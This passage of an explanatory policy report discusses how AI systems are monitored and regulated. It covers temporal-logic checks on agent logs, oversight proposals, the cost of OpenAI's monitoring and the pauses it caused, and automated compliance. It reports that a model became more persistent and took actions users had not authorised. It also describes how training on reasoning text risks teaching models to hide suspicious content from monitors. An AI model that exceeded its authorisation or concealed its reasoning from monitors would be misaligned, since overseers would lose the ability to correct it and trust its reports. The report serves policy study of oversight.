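Hospitals would run the system themselves, using automated checks and AI judges to select outputs for staff to review. Because many hospitals use the same models, Kellogg and colleagues also suggest a shared "monitoring commons" in which hospitals compare results without exchanging patient data. Comparing results this way requires all the hospitals to log their use of AI in the same way. It also requires reliable measures of each capability, many of which do not exist yet.

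### Rules that a program can check

Some rules depend on the order of events, and a language model reading a long log can lose track of their order. In the method described in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026), a language model or another classifier labels what happens at each step. An ordinary program then checks the labels against a rule written in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for describing sequences of events.

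Three symbols are enough for a simple example. ¬A means A is false. □A means A is true now and at every later step. A U B, read as "A until B", means B eventually becomes true and A is true at every step before then.

One of their sample rules for a sales agent is "Do not ship the product until after payment is confirmed." Let *ship* be true when the agent ships the product, and *pay* be true when the payment is confirmed. Assume that only one of these can happen at each step. A first attempt at the formula is:

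¬ship U pay

This is slightly too strict, because it requires a payment to arrive eventually. A customer who cancels an order has not made the agent break the rule. The formula should also allow for an agent that never ships anything, with ∨ meaning "or":

(¬ship U pay) ∨ □¬ship

After each step, the program computes what still has to be true for the agent to comply. The verdict is "satisfied" if nothing the agent does later could break the rule, and "violated" if the agent has already broken it and nothing later could repair the breach. Otherwise the program continues monitoring.

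| Step | What happens | Label | What remains of the rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A customer orders a lamp | None | The whole formula | Undecided |
| 2 | The agent ships the lamp | *ship* | False | Violated |
| 3 | The bank confirms the payment | *pay* | False | Violated |

At step 2, the left half of the formula fails because the agent shipped before the payment, and the right half fails because it shipped at all. The payment at step 3 comes too late. If it had come at step 2, the left half would have become true and the agent could have shipped the lamp at any time from then on. A shop with many orders would need a copy of the rule for each.

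Alamdari and colleagues tested the method on agents in three simulated settings: truck deliveries, cooking and science experiments. With small models doing the labelling, it matched or beat leading language models that judged the whole log themselves. In separate experiments, language models became much less accurate as related events got further apart and the number of rules grew. Another version predicts violations by sampling what the agent might do next, and intervenes when the risk is high. It significantly reduced violations, and agents did their tasks nearly as well as without it.

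The program's verdicts are provably correct only if every label is correct. If the labelling model makes an error at one step in 1,000, a run of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of containing at least one error, although many errors would not affect the verdict. Some rules also need rewriting before they are useful. A program can never detect a violation of the rule "every invoice must eventually be paid", because the payment might still be made later, so a regulator would have to add a deadline.

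The method also doesn't help much with a rule such as "do not assist fraud", because the formula is trivial and all the difficulty is in deciding whether the label "fraud" applies. The method is better suited to rules about definite actions by agents. For example, a regulator could require human authorisation for every payment above $10,000, have companies run the check on their own systems, and receive the verdicts with the steps that led to them.

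### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Who runs it | What an outside body sees | Trials so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared statistics | Companies, for a government | Totals | A related research programme at Anthropic | Companies produce their own figures |
| Public indicators | Any institution that can observe outputs | Patterns across many outputs | None, as the design is conceptual | Innocent use can look suspicious |
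| Embedded evaluators | Independent organisations | Selected systems, records and staff | Two METR assessments, with four OpenAI pilots announced | The company controls access |
| Continuous supervision | A public agency | Almost any company record | Established in banking, untried in AI | Needs many experts and the will to act |
| Oversight agents | Anyone with access to a model or its transcripts | What a model does in tests or records | Research by Transluce | Cannot show how common a problem is without usage data |
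| Monitoring by capability | Hospitals and other users | Comparable error figures | An imagined hospital case | Can hide a fault in one application |
| Temporal rules | Companies or auditors | Verdicts and the steps behind them | Three simulated settings | Depends on correct labels |

### State access to private conversations

A system that searches people's chats for fraud could later be used to search for critics of the government. Most of the proposals would not give officials access to any conversations. Companies could calculate the statistics themselves and withhold figures about small groups, as Clio does in ordinary use.

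That reply is good but incomplete. Totals can also be politically sensitive, such as the number of people in one city who asked how to organise a protest. Supervisors with broad powers to request documents could also ask for transcripts. A law could restrict which questions are allowed and require a court order for individual conversations, but these limits protect people only where courts are independent and the government obeys them.

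The objection is much weaker for a company's internal agents, because their records mostly describe the company's own work. An outside body can examine those records without reading the public's chats. Charnock and colleagues also consider these systems the most urgent to assess. Internal agents are therefore a sensible place to start, whatever a country later decides about chatbots.

### Tuning to a known monitor

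Once a company knows how an outside body will judge it, it may improve its score without improving anything else. For example, if a regulator treats a low number of flags as a sign of safety, a company has a reason to prefer monitors that flag less. A company can also do this by accident. Anthropic discovered that, because of a technical error, rewards in 8% of training episodes were partly based on the model's reasoning text, which risks teaching a model to leave out whatever looks suspicious.

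Outside bodies can respond by varying their questions, keeping some tests secret and making unannounced visits. The supervisors Wills proposes would be well placed to do this because they could ask for information that no standard report includes. But companies need to know what the law expects of them, and a supervisor who keeps changing the questions can seem arbitrary.

Secrecy matters less when the measure is the same as the goal. If training stops a company's sales agent from ever shipping before payment, the rule has worked. Secrecy matters most for indirect measures, such as the number of flags or the tone of a model's reasoning.

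### Growing close to the companies

*Regulatory capture* happens when regulators begin to serve the industry they oversee. Some hope for a well-paid job in the industry, while others spend so much time with company staff that they adopt their point of view. Continuous supervision increases both risks because the same officials deal with the same company for years and have wide discretion over what to pursue. Wills acknowledges the problem and notes that AI companies can offer much higher salaries than the public sector.

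Independent evaluators face similar pressures. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He also thinks Goodfire's pilot resembles contract work, because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings. Transluce is not accepting payment for its pilot but needs OpenAI's permission to come back.

Waiting periods help, such as the one-year wait before certain senior US bank examiners who leave their agency can take paid work from a bank they supervised. Agencies can also rotate staff between companies, although they lose some of the detailed knowledge that makes supervision useful with each move. Publishing findings is probably a better safeguard because outsiders can then see when a supervisor has been lenient. Having several organisations assess the same company would help for the same reason.

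### Models that run out of reach

None of these proposals lets anyone monitor an open-weight model on a private machine. A fraudster whose account keeps getting banned can download such a model and continue. The company's figures would then improve while the number of victims stayed the same. A government that relied on those figures alone would wrongly conclude that fraud had fallen, when it had only moved to another model. It would see the error if it also checked fraud reports from banks.

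Outside bodies can test open-weight models more thoroughly than closed ones, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run an investigator agent against it without asking permission. They can also work with hosting companies when a model runs on rented servers. Banks, websites and other targets can watch for attacks on their own systems, as Hugging Face did, whichever model the attacker uses. These measures would show what a model can do and some of the damage it does, but nobody would see the misuse as it happened.

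Monitoring the large developers would remain worthwhile because it covers the services most people use and the internal agents with access to a developer's most sensitive systems. But as open-weight models become more capable, a government can infer less about misuse in general from what those developers report.

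## What monitoring costs and whether it slows AI development

Monitoring takes computing power and staff time that a company could otherwise use to build models. Companies have published little about how much it takes. The most detailed figures come from OpenAI, which expanded its monitoring and delayed some of its research in August 2026.

### OpenAI's overhead and pauses

OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system needed extra computing equal to roughly 20% of the *inference* computing it monitored. Inference means running a model rather than adjusting its weights, and it is also part of reinforcement learning. This percentage varied substantially between kinds of training and testing.

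OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total computing it now monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A spokesperson said customers would not pay for the system, which covers internal research. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes the overhead as a fifth of a computing cluster, but that is too high. Monitoring adds 20 units of computing to every 100 units of monitored work, so even if OpenAI monitored everything on a cluster, monitoring would use 20 of every 120 units, or one-sixth.

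The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it announced these changes on 18 August. Meanwhile, it was doing smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather evidence that its models behaved as intended.

Monitoring explains only part of these delays. OpenAI used the two weeks to extend its monitoring and to strengthen its research systems against attack, and it attributed the "great cost and delays" to the security work. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided job by job what could resume, and in mid-August many jobs were still waiting to move to more isolated systems. A company with excellent monitors would still have needed to do most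 of this work, because monitoring doesn't fix sandbox vulnerabilities.

Anthropic took the opposite position that month, citing a 186-page risk report to argue that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. Both companies could have been right, since OpenAI had just discovered a large gap in its monitoring and had to close it quickly, although METR had also found gaps in Anthropic's monitoring in March. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave each a reason to present its choice favorably.

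OpenAI delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September, for a different reason. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

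That month, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. Those requirements include sandboxes, alignment tests and blocking harmful requests as well as monitoring, so the statement does not show how much monitoring alone slows releases.

| Cost or delay | Main reason | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | Monitoring | Roughly 20% of the inference computing monitored |
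| Pause in reinforcement learning | Monitoring and security | Two weeks, for models meant for release |
| Hold on the largest run | Checks on safeguards and alignment | No end date given in August |
| Isolation of research systems | Security | "Great cost and delays", with no figure |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back | Unauthorised behaviour | Never released as planned |

### How much delay 20% represents

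Suppose all of a company's computing carried the 20% overhead, and its computing doubled every nine months. After *t* months it would have 2^(*t*/9) times as much computing as at the start. To do as much research as an otherwise identical rival with no monitoring, it would need 1.2 times the rival's computing. The time it takes to grow by that factor is

*t* = 9 × log₂ 1.2 ≈ 2.4 months

The company would therefore run about 2.4 months behind its rival. The gap would stay the same because both companies would keep growing at the same rate. It would double only if the overhead rose to 44%, since 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44.

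The delay is shorter if the company monitors only part of its computing.

| Share of computing monitored | Overhead on all computing | One-time delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 2.4 months |
| 50% | 10% | 1.2 months |
| 25% | 5% | 19 days |
| 10% | 2% | 8 days |

By the same arithmetic, a two-week pause in all work reduces progress as much as a permanent overhead of about 3.6%. A hold lasting months could reduce it far more.

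This is only an illustration, because OpenAI's true share is unknown and progress depends on researchers' ideas and time as well as on computing. A company also can't always buy more computing when it needs it. When computing is scarce, monitoring uses capacity that could otherwise serve paying customers. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that heavy use of Astra led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September.

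The overhead can also fall. Anthropic's latest classifiers need 3.5% of the computing that its original ones did, although screening chats for questions about weapons is easier than judging what an agent did over several hours. More efficient chips and models will lower the percentage overhead only if they reduce the computing needed for monitoring by a larger proportion than for the work being monitored.

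The calculation also leaves out interruptions, such as the pauses OpenAI requires when staff can't quickly clear a serious alert. If one false alarm a week stopped a training run for 12 hours, the run would lose 7% of its time in addition to the computing overhead. Reducing false alarms would therefore speed up research as well as save reviewers' time.

### Staff, small firms and rivals

The largest cost of monitoring may be engineers' time rather than computing. Engineers who are building monitors have less time to design the next model. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety when it paused training.

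O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, warn that the opportunity cost of regulation may exceed the direct cost over time, because lost growth compounds. In the calculation above, a constant overhead would not have this effect. But the loss could compound if monitoring left a company with less money for new computers, lowering its growth rate and widening the gap every year.

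Monitoring may also favour large firms. The computing cost scales with use, so small companies pay little, but every company needs people to build the monitors and answer alerts at night. Suppose that takes 20 people who cost $6 million a year. A company with $30 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of it on the team, while one with $50 million would spend 12%.

Estimates for other rules suggest that this concern is reasonable. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a study that found the EU's data protection law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, cite an estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system. But that estimate covers far more than monitoring and dates from 2021, three years before the EU adopted the Act.

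Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by exempting small developers, as California does with its heaviest duties. Writing for OpenAI, which supports this approach, Lehane (2026) argues in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that safety requirements should apply only to the few well-resourced laboratories with the most capable systems, and should not entrench incumbents or drive innovation overseas. However, models from outside those laboratories will increasingly approach today's most advanced ones, as Lehane also expects. An exemption based on company size would then leave some very capable models unmonitored.

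Competition between the large developers is harder to deal with. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). A company that spends heavily on monitoring could therefore face pressure to cut back as soon as a competitor does without it. In September 2026, Altman discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with other laboratories, according to Siddiqui, but agreement looked difficult.

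Such an agreement may not bind foreign competitors. O'Keefe and Frazier note the fear that strict rules could cause the United States to lose its lead over China, although China also regulates its own AI industry. A delay of a few weeks could matter a great deal to a country whose lead is two months rather than two years.

### How monitoring can speed up release

A company that can catch a model's faults during use does not have to find them all before release. For example, OpenAI restored limited access to its long-running model after adding more monitoring. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, notes that the persistence that let the model work for long periods also gave it more chances to do things users had not authorised. Without monitoring, OpenAI could have made the model less persistent, and so less useful, or kept it out of use until the tests improved.

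Monitoring can also replace some blocking. OpenAI argues that no company could completely prevent misuse of its models for cyberattacks without severely harming the people who use them for defence. With monitoring, OpenAI can let a security engineer ask about a software flaw and respond later if the same account starts attacking other people's systems.

Monitoring may also be worthwhile as insurance against shutdowns. A company that spends an extra 5% of its computing on monitoring for a year gives up about two and a half weeks' worth. If the monitors prevent one two-week shutdown a year, they save almost as much computing as they use, not counting any harm to the public they prevent. The summer's attack on Hugging Face is some evidence for this, because it led to stoppages across OpenAI's research. But an earlier warning would not have removed the weaknesses in OpenAI's sandboxes, so some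 of the delay would probably have happened anyway.

Early release is a bad choice when the harm could be irreversible, even with close monitoring. A monitor that detects a wave of fraudulent letters can stop later ones, but it may detect that a model has helped someone make a biological weapon too late to prevent the harm. For harms like that, a company still needs good evidence that the model is safe before releasing it.

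### When delay is the purpose

Some safety rules are meant to slow development. Once a model reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous capability, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release the model. The August slowdown happened partly because OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists similar commitments by other developers to halt development if worrying capabilities appear before the right safeguards are ready.

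On 30 November, OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligent AI becomes compared with people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each new threshold. OpenAI wants the first such check to cover how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI also says that its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that shared rules would reduce this disadvantage.

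The proposal doesn't specify the threshold or the evidence a developer would need to pass. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too dismissive, because the rule could stop a training run, but nobody can say whether it would until someone sets a threshold.

If a company pauses because it can't yet monitor a model, it loses time, but the safeguard is working as intended. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued similarly about the August pause, saying that a laboratory should get enough time to meet a safety standard rather than a delay of fixed length. On this view, the length of a pause matters less than what the company learns during it. Lehane also puts meeting the standard ahead of speed, writing that a company should slow down if it can't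 meet a safety standard otherwise.

Critics can reasonably reply that an open-ended standard may become an indefinite ban. Developers need to know in advance what evidence would meet the standard, especially since monitors for new kinds of misconduct can't be tested on real cases.

### Live testing in financial services

One middle course is to release a system to a limited number of real users while a regulator watches. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has tried this with its AI Live Testing programme. Its April 2025 consultation on the proposal received 67 responses, and Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reports that respondents welcomed it as a way to increase transparency and trust.

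The programme is for firms that are ready to put an AI system in front of customers. They test it in live market conditions and can ask the regulator what it expects of them (techUK, *FCA opens second cohort applications for AI live testing*, 2026). The second group of eight firms, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, began testing in April 2026. Advai, a specialist company, provides technical help with questions such as how to manage risk and monitor a system in use (Professional Paraplanner, *FCA announces second cohort for AI live testing*, 2026).

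Suppose a pension provider wants an AI assistant to answer customers' questions. The provider could start with 2,000 customers, have staff check a sample of the answers each day, and agree with the regulator on an error rate at which it would stop the trial. It would learn about mistakes that its own tests missed, and few customers would see them.

Firms could even save time by settling requirements with their regulators early. *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?* (Nassr and Mueller, 2026) describes firms and supervisors that struggle to say how a human in the loop should work in practice, or what counts as a fair enough result. A firm that doesn't know what its regulator will accept may delay a product for months.

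The FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether the firms launched sooner or caught more faults. The firms volunteered, so they are probably more careful than average. A small trial is also less useful against rare misuse, because a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations will most likely never appear in a trial with 2,000 customers.

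### Will AI make compliance cheap?

O'Keefe and Frazier predict that AI systems will do a growing share of compliance work, including testing models, watching for incidents, writing reports and corresponding with regulators. They call this *automated compliance*. They therefore expect following a rule to cost less in the future than it does today, while many arguments about the pace of AI development assume the cost will stay the same.

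They also list work that will stay expensive. AI agents cannot guard a data centre, and some tests are designed to use human participants. If a law requires a developer to wait six months before distributing a model, automation will not shorten the wait.

*Toward Compliance Zero* (Ohm 2025) makes the stronger claim that AI will bring the cost of compliance so close to zero that lawmakers should treat most regulations as imposing no compliance burden. But Ohm defines that burden as office work, such as interpreting rules and writing reports, and excludes any changes a law requires to the product itself. His definition therefore covers writing a quarterly report about a monitor but not running the monitor, so OpenAI's 20% overhead could stay the same even if Ohm is right. O'Keefe and Frazier use a broader definition that includes changes to products, and they expect larger remaining costs than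 Ohm does.

Marino and Lane think automation is unavoidable because AI systems change too quickly for human assessors, who may finish a review after the system has already changed. They propose a program that continuously checks a system against the law and passes any problem to a second program for repair. The checker would need complete and current information about the system, and they acknowledge that verifying information from outside suppliers is an unsolved problem.

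### Rules that wait for the technology

O’Keefe and Frazier's main proposal is an *automatability trigger*, a clause that delays a law until AI can largely automate compliance with it. Their example is a law against exporting certain models that could help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. Checking whether a model falls under the law currently takes human experts, which a small developer might not be able to afford. The law would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test met these conditions:

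- it wrongly includes no more than 1% of models and wrongly excludes no more than 1%
- every affected firm can buy it on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per model
- it produces a summary that a person can easily check

The numbers are placeholders that lawmakers could change. The price limit would protect every firm the law covers, including those slightly too large for a small-firm exemption. If lawmakers passed the law early, software companies would also know that a market for the test was coming.

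A trigger for monitoring would need much stricter limits. A 1% error rate may be acceptable when a regulator assesses a few hundred models, but it would produce 10 million false flags a day on a billion harmless conversations. Lawmakers would also need separate triggers for different harms, because a single trigger would either delay weapons screening or require agent monitoring too early. Anthropic can already screen chats for weapons questions with very little extra computing, while OpenAI's monitoring of agents still adds a fifth to the computing used by the agents it covers.

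The main danger is that the law takes effect too late. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that a dangerous capability could appear before the tools that make compliance cheap, leaving the law dormant when people need it most. Developers that dislike a law would also have a reason not to share the tools that would bring it into force. A lawmaker could limit both problems by setting a final date on which the law takes effect whether or not the tools exist, but this would give up the guaranteed limit on compliance costs.

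### What compliance tools can do so far

In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026), Tao, Kahraman and colleagues tested tools that are supposed to tell developers what the AI Act requires of them. They found 45 tools and selected 12, then ran eight of these on six imaginary systems, including a spam filter and software that screens job applicants.

Ten of the 12 tools covered the Act's rules on banned practices and on which systems are high-risk. Only four or five covered each of the continuing duties for high-risk systems, such as managing risk, keeping records and arranging human oversight. The reports were also vague. On average, 65% of their sentences contained hedging words such as "may", and most of their instructions restated a duty without explaining how to carry it out. One chatbot first classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer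 to high-risk when the user objected.

Tao and colleagues conclude that the tools are useful only for early orientation and could give developers a false sense of compliance. But their study is a weak test of O'Keefe and Frazier's prediction, because only two of the 12 tools used AI and the researchers chose the tools in September 2025. In one comparison, a chatbot answered a prompt incorrectly when it ran on GPT-4o and correctly when it ran on GPT-5, which suggests that some of the faults will disappear as models improve.

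The gaps in coverage may last longer, because a questionnaire has the same limits as an auditor's checklist. A tool would need access to the running system to establish whether logs are complete or oversight works, and a company may not want to give an outside vendor that access.

### How to tell whether monitoring slows development

Release dates alone are poor evidence of whether monitoring slows AI development. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, less than a month after it announced its pauses, but Altman had said that the pauses would affect later models. Releases can also be delayed for reasons other than monitoring, and the dates don't show which reason applied. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that in June the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and approved access customer by customer.

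For each delayed model or training run, a company could record the planned date, the actual date and the reason for the delay. It could also record the share of its computing that it monitors, the overhead that monitoring adds to that share, and the hours that runs were stopped because of alerts, with false alarms counted separately. It should separate release delays from research delays, since a company can hold back a product while it continues to train the next one.

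Outsiders could look for a change in how fast models improve, using OpenAI's published history of its models' scores on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the models fell behind their earlier trend after August 2026 and the gap then stayed the same size, that would be consistent with a one-time delay. A growing gap would mean that something was slowing the rate of progress. Neither pattern would show that monitoring was the cause, and a delay of 2.4 months could easily be too small to distinguish from normal variation.

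There are too few companies for comparing them to help much. OpenAI paused in August and Anthropic did not, but the two differ in so many other ways that a later difference in their progress would prove little.

The best evidence would come from a trial in which one company introduces a new monitor to a random half of its research teams two months before the rest, then compares how many experiments each half finished. The company would have to give each half a fixed amount of computing. Otherwise the unmonitored teams could use any computing the monitored teams lost, and the comparison would overstate how much monitoring slows research.
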